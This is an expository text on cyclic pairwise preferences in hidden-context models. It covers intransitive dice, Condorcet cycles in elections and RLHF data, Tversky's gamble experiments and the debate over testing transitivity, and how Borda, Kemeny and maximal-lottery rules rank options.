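The smallest probability in a cycle can be higher when the cycle is longer. A ranking can satisfy at most n − 1 of the n preferences in a cycle of n options, so the n probabilities sum to at most n − 1 and the smallest is at most (n − 1)/n. Usiskin (1964), in *Max-Min Probabilities in the Voting Paradox*, gives this limit and notes that it is easy to reach. One way is to take a single ranking of the n options, repeatedly move the top option to the bottom to produce n rankings, and make those rankings equally likely.

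An ordinary die illustrates the case n = 6. Let X be the number rolled and Y the next number up, with 1 following 6. Y beats X unless the roll is 6. Four more options continue the pattern, each one step up from the last. Each option beats the one before it with probability 5/6, and X beats the sixth with the same probability. All six options take the values 1 to 6 equally often, so they all have an average utility of 3.5. If each option had its own die, every pairwise probability would be one half.

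Cycles can also occur when the utilities are independent, but only weaker ones, and only if the random errors have different distributions for different options. According to *Intransitive Dice* (2013), Steinhaus and Trybuła first noticed such cycles in 1959. The strongest possible cycle of three has a probability of about 0.618 at each step, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. The following independent options reach it:

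- Option a has utility 4 with probability 0.618, and otherwise 1.
- Option b always has utility 3.
- Option c has utility 2 with probability 0.618, and otherwise 5.

Option a beats b when a's utility is 4, and b beats c when c's utility is 2. Each has probability 0.618. Option c beats a when c's utility is 5, which has probability 0.382, or when c's utility is 2 and a's is 1, which has probability 0.618 × 0.382 = 0.236. The total probability that c beats a is therefore also 0.618.

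For four independent options the limit is 2/3. Bradley Efron's dice reach it, with the faces (0, 0, 4, 4, 4, 4), (3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3), (2, 2, 2, 2, 6, 6) and (1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5). Each die beats the next with probability 2/3, and the last beats the first. Vuksanovic and Hildebrand (2020), in *On cyclic and nontransitive probabilities*, give the formula for any number of options n:

1 − 1 / (4 cos²(π/(n + 2)))

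| Options in the cycle | Limit with shared contexts | Limit with independent utilities |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.618 |
| 4 | 0.750 | 0.667 |
| 6 | 0.833 | 0.707 |
| 10 | 0.900 | 0.732 |
| No limit on the number | approaches 1 | approaches 0.750 |

Vuksanovic and Hildebrand also quote the exact condition for three options with independent utilities, which Trybuła found in 1961. Let x, y and z be the probabilities that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If all three are at least one half and x is the smallest, the condition is x + yz ≤ 1. With shared contexts, the condition is only x + y + z ≤ 2. For example, probabilities of 0.55, 0.65 and 0.8 are possible with shared contexts, because they sum to 2, but not with independent utilities, because 0.55 + 0.65 × 0.8 = 1.07.

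Models with independent utilities and models with shared contexts differ more in the cycles they can produce than in their preference tables as a whole. Suppose we pick three numbers between 0 and 1 at random as the probabilities that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Vuksanovic and Hildebrand calculate that independent utilities can produce these numbers with probability 0.628. For shared contexts, the probability is 2/3. Independent utilities can produce a cycle with all three numbers above one half for 1.1% of the random triples, compared with 2.1% (one in 48) for shared contexts.

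### Any pattern of majorities is possible

These limits restrict the size of the majorities but not their direction. David McGarvey proved in 1953 that for any number of options, and any choice of which option wins each pair, some collection of rankings produces exactly those majorities.

The proof constructs a set of equally likely rankings, two for each pair of options. If a should beat b, the first ranking starts with a, then b, and lists the other options in any order. The second lists those other options in reverse order and ends with a, then b. Both rankings put a above b, and they cancel out on every other pair because they disagree there. For n options this takes n(n − 1) rankings, and each winner has a pairwise probability of ½ + 1/(n(n − 1)). For a cycle of three, the construction gives Condorcet's three rankings, each of them twice, with probabilities of 2/3. For ten options the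 probabilities are only 0.511.

Five options form ten pairs, so there are 1,024 possible patterns of majorities without ties. Only 120 of them are rankings, and each of the other 904 contains a cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, show that if there are no ties, any cycle contains a cycle of three. In a longer cycle, a beats b, b beats c, and so on back to a. If c beats a, then a, b and c form a cycle of three. If a beats c, we can leave out b and still have a cycle, now shorter by one. Repeating this step eventually produces a cycle of three.

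### What rules cycles out

McGarvey's construction needs the right mixture of rankings, which some plausible restrictions on the contexts rule out. The best-known restriction comes from the economist Duncan Black. Suppose we can line up the options, say chatbot answers from short to long, and each context has an ideal length, with utility falling steadily on either side of it. Economists call such rankings single-peaked, and they never produce a cycle in the majority relation, however the ideals vary. If no two options tie, the option preferred at the median ideal beats all the others.

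The reason is that among any three answers, the middle one is never the worst. Suppose b lies between a and c, and that a majority of contexts favors a over b, a majority favors b over c, and a majority favors c over a. Every context that puts a above b must also put b above c, since otherwise b would be last. So a beats c in all of these contexts, which make up more than half of the total, and this contradicts the majority for c over a. The same argument excludes a cycle in the other direction.

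In Condorcet's example, each option comes last in one of the three contexts, so no arrangement of the options on a line works. If a, b and c are a short, a medium and a long answer, the third context ranks them long, short, medium, as would suit a reader who wants either full detail or none. The economist Amartya Sen later showed that a cycle of three is also impossible if one option is never the best or never in the middle, provided no context has ties.

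These restrictions are strong, and there is no general reason to expect hidden contexts to satisfy them. They are most plausible when the contexts differ along a single dimension, such as how much detail readers want, and least plausible when the contexts are different criteria, because an answer that ranks in the middle on one criterion can be the worst on another.

### How often cycles occur in random models

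How often majority preferences form a cycle depends on what is random. In the simplest model, each of a large number of judges independently picks one of the six rankings of three options, with equal probabilities. The majority relation then has a cycle with probability 0.088 (Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman, 2003, *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles*). If the weights of the six rankings are themselves random, with every set of weights equally likely, the probability is 1/16. Liu and colleagues estimated this second probability by simulation at about 6%.

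The figure of 0.088 measures sampling error. When all rankings are equally likely, every p(a,b) is one half, so the underlying table has no cycle, and the cycles that appear in samples come from small chance majorities. Tsetlin and colleagues prove that this is the worst case for three options. As the sample grows, the probability of a cycle goes to zero unless the underlying distribution ties all three pairs or already has a cycle.

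Smaller samples can easily show a cycle when the true majority relation has none. To adapt an example of theirs, suppose the rankings a, b, c and b, c, a and c, a, b have probabilities 0.502, 0.249 and 0.249. The true majority relation ranks a above b above c. But p(a,c) is only 0.502, so a majority of 101 judges prefers c to a with probability of about 0.48. Since a almost certainly beats b and b almost certainly beats c in the same sample, the probability of a cycle is also about 0.48. With a million judges, it is only a few in 100,000.

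How often random dice form cycles depends on how the dice are drawn. *The probability that a random triple of dice is transitive* (Polymath, 2022) considers dice with n faces, each a number from 1 to n, whose total is the same as that of an ordinary n-sided die. If A beats B and B beats C, the probability that A beats C is approximately one half for large n, so the first two results give almost no information about the third. About a quarter of random triples therefore form a cycle. The fixed total gives all the dice the same average, which removes the most obvious way for one to be better than another. *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (2018) explains that a random triple of dice from other distributions can be free of cycles with high probability.

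### Large sets of responses

Liu and colleagues prove that if at least three people each rank n language model responses, the probability of a cycle among them is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants, so it approaches one exponentially fast as n grows. They infer that fitting a single score to each response, as RLHF normally does, cannot fully capture human preferences.

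The theorem covers two cases. In one, all rankings are equally likely. In the other, each response has a positive weight between two fixed bounds, and a person builds a ranking from the top by repeatedly picking one of the remaining responses with probability proportional to its weight.

The number of triples partly explains the result. If three people rank three responses at random, they produce a cycle only when they hold Condorcet's three rankings or the reverse of all three. This happens in 12 of 216 cases, or 5.6%. A set of 100 responses contains 161,700 triples, so we should expect about 9,000 cycles of three.

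More importantly for hidden-context models, the theorem's cycles exist only in the votes of a finite panel, and they come from the chance of who is on it. In the weighted case, each ranking lists the responses in the order their alarms go off, as in the derivation of Bradley–Terry. The probability that a randomly drawn person prefers one response to another is therefore given exactly by the Bradley–Terry formula. This means the population has a single utility for each response, and its majority relation has no cycle. When all rankings are equally likely, every pair is tied in the population.

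So the theorem shows that no scoring can agree with every majority in a small panel that ranks very many responses. It doesn't show that the population's preferences form cycles, and in its model a single score describes them perfectly. Cycles become nearly certain as the number of responses grows, but Dong and colleagues cite the result as if this happened as the number of annotators grows. With a fixed set of responses and unequal weights, adding annotators makes cycles disappear.

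Liu and colleagues also prove that, in the same model, a Condorcet winner (a response that beats every other by majority) becomes rare as the number of responses n grows. With a panel of three, its probability falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n, and with larger panels the rate approaches 1/n. This result also assumes that the panel size stays fixed as n grows.

### Cycles in recorded votes

Real elections almost always have a Condorcet winner. *BallotRank* (2026) finds one in 536 of 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States and in 1,056 of 1,070 local elections in Scotland. *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) mentions only one earlier documented case without a Condorcet winner among hundreds of ranked-choice elections, a 2021 city council race in Minneapolis. The Minneapolis cycle might have disappeared if voters had been able to rank all five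 candidates. *On the (Sample) Condorcet Efficiency of Majority Rule* rarely finds a cycle in samples drawn from national election surveys in Germany, France and the United States.

Condorcet winners are less common in small online polls. *BallotRank* finds one in only 73.6% of 22,309 polls on the Condorcet Internet Voting Service, a free website for ranked votes. Electowiki's *Condorcet winner criterion* reports that Andrew Myers, who runs the site, found a winner in 83% of its non-political polls with at least ten votes and in 98.8% of those with at least 300. Ties and accidents of small samples would produce such an increase if they caused most of the failures, though large and small polls may also differ in their subjects.

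None of these figures counts cycles directly. A poll can lack a Condorcet winner because two options tie for first place, which is common with few voters. An election can also have a Condorcet winner and still contain a cycle among the other candidates.

The election figures are also weak evidence that cycles are rare among language model responses. Elections usually have few candidates, and those candidates often fall along a line from political left to right, which makes voters' rankings closer to single-peaked. *Condorcet cycles*, a page on the voting-reform site RangeVoting.org, cites Black's theorem as a reason to expect fewer cycles in real elections than in random ones. A language model, by contrast, can produce thousands of responses to one prompt, and people may judge them by several criteria at once.

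## Do individual people choose as if a context were drawn at random?

A person who faces the same choice many times often chooses differently from one time to the next. A hidden-context model can describe both this variation within one person and the variation across a group. For one person, it assumes that they always have a complete ranking of the options, that this ranking varies with mood, attention or circumstances, and that each choice follows the current ranking. Psychologists have tested this mostly by asking people to choose repeatedly between the same few gambles.

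Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), illustrate the idea with a professor who meets a student on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays and teaches in a different building each day. The student always offers two of three meeting places, and the professor always picks the one nearer to that day's classroom. Over 30 offers of each pair, the professor picks the alumni center over the library 20 times, the library over the coffee shop 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni center 20 times. These totals look like a circular preference, even though the professor follows the same rule every day. This is Condorcet's example again, with days of the week as the contexts.

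### Erring judges and changeable judges

Suppose someone chooses a over b in 60% of trials. This person may always prefer a but choose b by mistake in the other 40%, by misreading the question or misjudging the options. The same share would result if the person preferred a in 60% of contexts and never made a mistake.

Asking the question twice helps tell the two judges apart only if the context lasts long enough. If the errors are independent, the erring judge gives the same answer twice with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. The changeable judge always gives the same answer twice if one mood covers both questions. If the mood is instead drawn again independently for the second question, the changeable judge repeats an answer with probability 0.52, just like the erring judge.

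Comparing choices across several pairs can sometimes distinguish a judge who has one fixed ranking but makes errors from a judge whose ranking changes. If the fixed judge errs less than half the time on every pair, most choices on each pair follow the ranking, so the choices must satisfy weak stochastic transitivity. The changeable judge's choices only have to satisfy the triangle condition. Many tables of choice probabilities satisfy both conditions, and we can't tell from them which kind of judge made the choices.

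### Tversky's gambles

The best-known experiment is by the psychologist Amos Tversky. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, used five gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Participants saw the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to win. Tversky expected some people to ignore these small differences and choose the larger prize. He expected the same people to choose e over a, because e's chance of winning was visibly better. They would then prefer a to b, b to c, c to d, d to e, and e to a. He called this kind of rule a lexicographic semiorder. Someone who follows it compares the options on one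 attribute and considers the next only if the difference on the first is too small to matter.

Tversky screened eighteen Harvard undergraduates in a preliminary session and kept the eight who mostly chose the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles but preferred e to a. Over five weekly sessions, each of them chose 20 times from each of the ten pairs, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier answers harder to remember. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, and Tversky's statistical test rejected the condition for five.

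One of the eight students later described almost exactly the rule Tversky had in mind. When asked whether the rule might lead to intransitive choices, the student replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure." If the description is accurate, this student's preferences formed a cycle at a single moment, which a hidden-context model doesn't allow.

Tversky's statistical test was wrong, however. Weak stochastic transitivity is a set of inequalities, and the test used a distribution that is correct only for equations. Regenwetter and colleagues report that Iverson and Falmagne redid the analysis in 1985 and found only one significant violation. Few people noticed the correction. Regenwetter and colleagues found more than 600 citations of Tversky over two decades and fewer than 25 of the correction. A Bayesian reanalysis in 2005 favoured Tversky's conclusion again, but it did not consider models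 in which rankings vary.

The selection of participants matters less because Tversky wanted to know whether reliable cycles can occur at all. He said he wasn't asking whether human preferences are transitive in general, so his results provide little evidence about how common cycles are.

A deeper problem is that varying rankings can produce the same cycles. Take the ranking a, b, c, d, e and repeatedly move the top gamble to the bottom. This gives five rankings. If they are equally likely, they come remarkably close to the choices of Tversky's first participant:

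| Choice | Participant 1 | Five rankings |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| a over c | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| a over d | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| a over e | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| b over c | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| b over d | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| b over e | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| c over d | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| c over e | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| d over e | 0.85 | 0.80 |

With 20 choices per pair, every difference is smaller than one standard error. But it is hard to believe that anyone has these five rankings. One of them is e, a, b, c, d, which puts the gamble with the smallest prize first and the one with the largest prize second. Someone who weighs prizes against chances would more plausibly have one favourite and like the other gambles less the further they are from it. Such rankings, called single-peaked, can't produce a majority cycle. The general hidden-context model fits this participant anyway because it places no restriction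 on the rankings.

### Testing the triangle condition

Regenwetter and colleagues tested the general model directly. With five options, the model requires only that every set of three satisfy the triangle condition. Six of Tversky's eight participants violated the condition in their observed shares, but only one did so to a statistically significant degree. This participant chose a over d in 12 of 20 trials and d over e in all 20, but a over e in only 5. If d beats e in every context, a must beat e in every context where a beats d, so a should have beaten e at least 60% of the time.

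They then ran their own experiment with 18 undergraduates at the University of Illinois, whom they did not screen. There were three sets of five gambles. The first set was Tversky's, with prizes adjusted for inflation to range from $22.40 to $28.00. In the second, every gamble had an average payoff of about $8.80, which made the trade-offs harder. The prizes in the third were gift certificates for sandwiches, movie rentals, coffees, paperbacks and CDs. Each participant chose between the gambles in every pair 20 times, and at the end played one of the chosen gambles for real. The computer alternated between the sets and inserted other gambles so that participants would not recognize repeated pairs.

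| Set of gambles | Participants who violated the condition | Significant violations |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky's, with larger prizes | 4 of 18 | 1 |
| Equal average payoffs | 8 of 18 | 1 |
| Gift certificates | 6 of 18 | 0 |

The same person, Participant 16, produced both significant violations. The other 17 participants' choices fitted the model in all three sets. With 54 tests at the 5% level, we would expect two or three significant results by chance even if the model were true of everyone.

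Participants had to pick one gamble even if they had no preference. Regenwetter and Davis-Stober later let people say they were indifferent, and tested a model of rankings with ties. This model also fitted the data, though Davis-Stober and colleagues note that it already requires 75,834 inequalities with five options.

The professor in the example violates weak stochastic transitivity but satisfies the triangle condition. Regenwetter and colleagues add a second professor, who chooses the alumni center over the library 90% of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90% of the time, and the alumni center over the coffee shop 70% of the time. This professor satisfies weak stochastic transitivity but violates the triangle condition, which requires the last figure to be at least 80%. The results can differ because weak stochastic transitivity depends only on which option in each pair is chosen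 more often, while the triangle condition also depends on how often it is chosen.

The triangle condition is also stricter overall than weak stochastic transitivity. *Rationality or Irrationality of Preferences?* (Guo, 2018) reprints a calculation that only 5% of all possible tables for five options satisfy the triangle condition. About 12% satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, since 120 of the 1,024 patterns of majorities are rankings. With three options, 67% of tables satisfy the triangle condition, so passing a test on three options is much weaker evidence for the model than passing one on five.

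The figure of 5% still makes the model look easier to refute than it is. Regenwetter and colleagues simulated data from 1,000 random tables that violate the condition, and their test detected the violation 76.6% of the time. But most random tables don't resemble a person's choices. Someone who flips a coin for every choice satisfies the condition, because every probability is one half. So does someone who always prefers a to b, b to c and c to a but makes mistakes a third of the time, because the probabilities of choosing a over b, b over c and c over a are then 2/3 each.

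Regenwetter and colleagues also applied their test to an experiment on gray jays, but here the results counted against the model. Four of the 12 birds violated the condition significantly, far more birds than chance would explain.

### Birnbaum's objection

Michael Birnbaum agrees that the evidence for intransitive preferences is weak, but he thinks this test can't settle the matter. In *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (2011), he imagines a person who compares three options in each of 100 blocks of trials. In 66 blocks the person prefers a to b, b to c and c to a. In the other 34, all three preferences are reversed. Every block contains a cycle, but the three probabilities are 0.66 each and sum to 1.98, so the data pass the test.

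He therefore recommends recording the whole pattern of choices in each block. In his "true and error" model, a person's true preferences stay fixed within a block and may change between blocks, and they may be cyclic. Each choice also has its own chance of error, e, which is below one half. If the person truly prefers a to b in a share q of blocks, and answers the question twice in each block, the probability of choosing a both times is

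q(1 − e)² + (1 − q)e²

The probability of giving two different answers is 2e(1 − e), which doesn't depend on q. If 18% of repeated questions get different answers, then e is 0.10. The model can therefore separate errors from changes of taste, provided that tastes don't change within a block.

Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, asked hundreds of people to choose between gambles like Tversky's. In one condition, 327 people made each choice twice. For one pair of gambles, 71 people switched, whereas about 146 would have if the two answers had been independent. This mostly shows that people differ from each other, and is little evidence of whether one person's tastes vary. Birnbaum estimates that about 1% of participants in this condition were truly intransitive on the three gambles he analysed.

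Birnbaum's evidence about individuals comes from the 2011 experiment. For 15 of the 18 participants, the further apart two rounds of choices were in time, the less alike they were. If each person were equally likely to show this trend or its opposite, the probability of 15 or more showing it would be 0.004. So people's tastes seem to have drifted during the session.

Birnbaum also noticed that Participant 4 produced the same cycle of four gambles in 12 of 20 rounds. If the participant drew a new ranking for each choice, this cycle would appear in any one round with probability at most 0.316, and in 12 or more of 20 rounds with probability 0.008. The original test had not rejected the model for this person. Five gambles give five sets of four to examine, so he allows that the result may be a coincidence.

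### The reply

Regenwetter, Dana, Davis-Stober and Guo replied that Birnbaum's method needs too much data. Five gambles allow 1,024 patterns of choices, and an average of 25 observations per pattern would take 256,000 choices. Estimating the ten pairwise probabilities with 25 observations each takes only 250.

Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013), in *Reply*, tested the independence of repeated choices in the 2011 data by counting how often participants switched between successive answers to the same question. Of 540 series of answers, 17 (3%) failed the test, no more than expected by chance. They also applied Birnbaum's newer tests of independence to all three sets of gambles. The sets alternated throughout the session, so any drift should have affected all three, but nobody failed in all three.

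These results make a large drift unlikely. A small one is still possible, because a slow change that appears when all ten pairs are combined is easy to miss in a series of only 20 answers.

Drift would be more of a problem for the statistical test than for the hidden-context model. If the distribution of rankings changes during a session, the table for the whole session is an average of tables that satisfy the triangle condition, so it satisfies the condition too. Drift does contradict the stronger claim that people draw a new context independently for each choice.

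Cha and colleagues also criticize the blocks in Birnbaum's model. Participants don't know where one block ends and the next begins, so there is no reason for their tastes to change only at those points. If tastes could change at any time, the model would fit any data. Birnbaum's rejoinder, *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable*, notes that Cha and colleagues conceded that pairwise proportions give the wrong diagnosis in his invented examples. The two sides still disagree about whether real people resemble those examples. When Cha and colleagues dropped the first four rounds of the 2011 data to allow for warming up, the model still fitted almost everyone, but Participant 4's violation became significant.

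### Comparing models person by person

A model in which people's rankings vary can fit their choices well even if no one's ranking varies. Birnbaum thinks that most people in the 2011 experiment had one fixed ranking and made errors. In *Transitive in Our Preferences, But Transitive in Different Ways*, Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober (2014) compared several models of variable choice for each person separately. Transitive models described most people well, but no single explanation of the variability fit everyone.

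Guo made a similar comparison that included threshold models, in which people ignore small differences, as in Tversky's rule, but the threshold for ignoring them varies from choice to choice. These models allow cycles within a single context. In an experiment Guo ran in 2012, the model of varying rankings fitted 64 of 67 people in the first session and all 54 who returned for a second. One of the threshold models fitted 51 people in the first session and 40 in the second. On Tversky's data, the same threshold model fitted all eight participants and the ranking model fitted six.

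Guo also calculated Bayes factors, which favor models that rule out more of the possible results. For the two sets of cash gambles in the 2011 experiment, the ranking model had the highest Bayes factor of the five models in only 5 of the 36 combinations of person and set. This is weaker evidence for cycles than it seems, because the threshold models allow for people who always take the larger prize or always take the better chance, and these people's choices never form cycles. But the ranking model also failed for Participant 16's choices between Tversky's gambles, while two threshold models fitted them.

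Birnbaum doubts that people follow Tversky's rule even when their choices form a cycle, because other experiments show that they weigh prizes and chances together. He suspects that two discs with slightly different black areas look the same to them. Tversky's follow-up fits this explanation: when he doubled the differences between neighbouring chances, the number of students who met his criterion for a cycle fell from 13 of 36 to 6.

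Later experiments have not settled the question. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, review six replications of Tversky's task and find that many individuals violate weak stochastic transitivity in a predictable way. Butler (2020), in *Intransitive preferences or choice errors?*, discusses lotteries that work like intransitive dice, so that someone who always picks the probable winner of each pair makes cyclic choices. Birnbaum reanalysed Butler's data with the true-and-error model, and Butler says the results generally support the evidence of cycles.

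The triangle test ignores the direction of the cycles, which is also evidence. All the violations in Tversky's original experiment went the way he had predicted: people chose the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles and the better chance of winning when comparing distant ones. Rankings that vary can produce such a cycle, but they can produce the opposite one equally well, so the general model gives no reason to expect either.

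## How do Borda, Condorcet and Kemeny turn the averages into a ranking?

A table of pairwise probabilities compares options two at a time, but people choosing among them usually want a single winner or a full ranking. The majority relation gives a ranking only if it has no cycles, and even then someone has to decide whether a 51% majority should count as much as a 90% majority. Voting theorists have worked on this problem since the eighteenth century, with voters in place of contexts, and their rules apply unchanged to hidden-context models.

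### Five rules and one example

- An option's Borda score is its average pairwise probability against the other options. Borda's rule ranks the options by this score.
- A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other with pairwise probability above one half.
- An option's Copeland score is the number of options it beats by majority, minus the number it loses to.
- The Kemeny ranking is the ranking that agrees most with the table. To find a ranking's agreement, add up p(x,y) for every pair in which the ranking places x above y.
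- A maximal lottery is a random choice among the options that wins at least half the time, on average, against any option.

In 1781, Jean-Charles de Borda described a rule in which each voter ranks n options, and an option gets n − 1 points for a first place, n − 2 for a second place, and so on down to 0 for a last place. An option's points in a ranking equal the number of options below it, so its average points over all contexts are the sum of its pairwise probabilities. Dividing this sum by n − 1 gives the Borda score, so points and Borda scores put the options in the same order. If two options tie in a context, each gets half a point.

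Suppose 40% of contexts rank the options a, b, c, another 35% rank them b, c, a, and the remaining 25% rank them c, a, b. The table of pairwise probabilities is then:

| | a | b | c | Sum against the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 1.05 |
| b | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| c | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.85 |

Option a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, so the majority relation is a cycle with no Condorcet winner. Each option has one win and one loss, which gives it a Copeland score of 0. Borda's rule ranks b first, a second and c third. Counting points confirms this for b, which gets 2 points in 35% of contexts and 1 point in 40%, for an average of 1.10.

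The ranking a, b, c has an agreement of 0.65 + 0.75 + 0.40 = 1.80. The next best is b, c, a with 1.70, and none of the other four exceeds 1.50, so Kemeny's rule puts a first. In a cycle of three, the rule always overrides the smallest majority, which here is the 0.60 for c over a.

The maximal lottery picks a with probability 0.5, b with 0.2 and c with 0.3. Against a, it wins with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.35 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.5, counting a against itself as a tie. It also wins half the time against b and against c. No single option does as well, since each loses to another. The mathematics of games like this one, which resembles rock-paper-scissors, guarantees that a maximal lottery always exists. If a Condorcet winner exists, the lottery always picks it, which is why An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, describe maximal lotteries as a probabilistic extension of Condorcet's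 idea to cyclic preferences.

In a cycle of three options, the maximal lottery gives each option a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. Option b, which Borda's rule ranks first, gets the lowest probability because c and a are the most evenly matched pair.

A Condorcet winner may not exist, which is a practical problem for methods that search for one. In *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits*, Akash, Gajane and Singh (2026) design algorithms that learn which option is best by choosing what to compare next. They note that a standard dataset for ranking web pages has no Condorcet winner, whereas some option always has the highest Borda score.

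### A majority favourite that loses

Borda's rule can fail to pick a Condorcet winner. In the 60–30–10 example, a ranks first in 60% of contexts and beats both b and c with probability 0.6. But Borda's rule picks b, because b's pairwise probabilities sum to 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3, while a's sum to 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2.

This result occurs because option b is never last, while a is last in 40% of contexts. Halpern and colleagues say Borda's rule favours broad acceptability over deep support. They also report the standard criticism that it favours bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

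Borda's rule can override larger majorities when there are more options. Suppose a ranks first and b second in a share s of contexts, while b ranks first and a last in the rest. With n options, b has the higher Borda score whenever s is less than (n − 1)/n. With three options, a can therefore lose even if it ranks first in just under two thirds of contexts. With ten options, it can lose even if it ranks first in 89% of them.

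### Scores and circles

Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, show how to identify exactly where Borda's rule and majority rule differ. They split the margin of each option a over another option b, p(a,b) − p(b,a), into a difference between two scores and a cyclic remainder.

When the data cover every pair equally, an option's score is the sum of its margins divided by the number of options. In the 40–35–25 example, a has margins of 0.30 over b and −0.20 over c, so its score is (0.30 − 0.20)/3 ≈ 0.033. The scores of b and c are 0.067 and −0.100.

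| Comparison | Margin | Difference in scores | Circular part |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 0.30 | −0.033 | 0.333 |
| b over c | 0.50 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| c over a | 0.20 | −0.133 | 0.333 |

The scores put the options in Borda's order, b, a, c. They are the scores whose differences best fit the margins by least squares. The circular part doesn't affect them, because it adds 1/3 to a's margin over b and subtracts 1/3 from a's margin over c, and it cancels in the same way for b and c. Borda's rule therefore uses only the score part, while the other rules also use the circular part.

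In the 60–30–10 example, the majority relation has no cycle, yet the circular part is 0.267. The scores alone would put b ahead of a by 0.067. Adding the circular part puts a ahead by 0.20, the actual margin.

The ranking a, b, c has margins of 1, 1 and −1 around the circle from a to b to c and back to a, so its circular part is their average, 1/3. The circular part is also 1/3 for b, c, a and for c, a, b, and it is −1/3 for the other three rankings. The circular part of a whole table is therefore one third of the difference when the total share of the other three rankings is subtracted from that of the first three. In the 60–30–10 example this is (0.9 − 0.1)/3 = 0.267. In the 40–35–25 example all the contexts have one of the first three rankings, so the circular part reaches its maximum of 1/3.

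Jiang and colleagues propose measuring how far the data are from having a meaningful ranking by the circular part's share of the total squared margins. This share is 88% in the 40–35–25 example and 30% in the 60–30–10 example. But it is 11% even when every context has the same ranking of three options, so with data on wins and losses, a moderate share can occur without any conflict between contexts.

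Jiang and colleagues applied the method to Netflix customers' ratings of six films and also found a circular share of 30%. The largest inconsistencies involved *Witness* and *October Sky*. The order of these two films varied between ranking methods, and Jiang and colleagues concluded that it should not be trusted. When some pairs are missing from the data, the circular part can also contain longer loops that don't show up in any group of three options.

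### When the rules agree

If the table satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, a Condorcet winner is always the Borda winner. Let a be the Condorcet winner and b any other option. By Davidson and Marschak's form of the condition, p(a,x) ≥ p(b,x) for every third option x. The two Borda sums are

a: p(a,b) + the sum of p(a,x) over all other x

b: p(b,a) + the sum of p(b,x) over all other x

The first term is larger for a, since p(a,b) is above one half and p(b,a) is below it. Every other term is at least as large for a as for b. So a has the higher Borda score.

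The same argument works for any pair with a majority, so when there are no ties, Borda's rule ranks the options in majority order. Copeland's and Kemeny's rules give the same order, and the maximal lottery picks its top option. Since every fixed-utility model satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, the choice of rule matters only when the contexts produce a table that no fixed-utility model fits. Moderate stochastic transitivity does not guarantee that the rules agree, because they disagree on the 60–30–10 table, which satisfies it.

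Even without the strong condition, Borda's rule never ranks a Condorcet winner last, because the Borda scores of all the options average one half and a Condorcet winner's score is above one half.

Donald Saari and Vincent Merlin worked out in 2000 how much Borda's and Kemeny's rankings can differ. According to Jiang and colleagues, Saari and Merlin proved that Borda's rule always ranks Kemeny's top option above Kemeny's bottom option, and that Kemeny's rule always ranks Borda's top option above Borda's bottom option. Any pair of rankings that meets both conditions can occur. With ten options, Kemeny's winner can therefore come ninth under Borda.

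Part of the theorem is easy to see. Kemeny's ranking has the highest possible agreement, so its top option can't have a Borda score below one half. If it did, moving it to the bottom would increase the agreement. Similarly, the bottom option's score can't be above one half.

### Rules as estimates of a true ranking

Condorcet believed that one ranking is objectively correct and that voters sometimes misjudge it. On this view, a rule should find the ranking or the winner most likely to be correct. *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* (Young, 1988) concludes that Condorcet found a statistically correct method for estimating the ranking, but was wrong to think that the majority winner is always most likely to be the best option. In some situations, Borda's rule gives the better estimate.

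Suppose each comparison is correct with the same probability q, above one half, and all errors are independent. If a certain ranking is the true one, the probability of the data is

q^(number of agreements) · (1 − q)^(number of disagreements)

This is highest for the ranking with the most agreements, which is the Kemeny ranking. The value of q makes no difference.

Finding the best option is a different problem, as ten comparisons of each pair will show. Suppose the results match the 60–30–10 table exactly: a beats b by 6 to 4, a beats c by 6 to 4, and b beats c by 9 to 1. The ranking a, b, c agrees with 21 of the 30 results, more than any other ranking. But a is the best option in two of the possible rankings, and so is b. With r = q/(1 − q), and all six rankings equally likely beforehand, the probabilities that each is the best are proportional to

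a: r²¹ + r¹³

b: r¹⁹ + r¹⁷

If q is 0.52, b is about 3% more likely than a to be the best, but if q is 0.6, a is about 62% more likely than b. They are equally likely when q is about 0.535, or about 0.504 with ten times as many comparisons in the same proportions. So Borda's winner is the better guess only when the judges are barely more reliable than a coin flip and there are few comparisons.

When q is close to one half, option a's chance of being the best depends almost entirely on the number of comparisons it won, which is its Borda score. The rankings that put a first include every order of the other options equally often, so the results between those other options cancel out.

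This argument applies only when contexts differ because of error, not taste. Assuming a single q is also strong, because it implies that judges are as likely to confuse the best option with the worst as with the second best.

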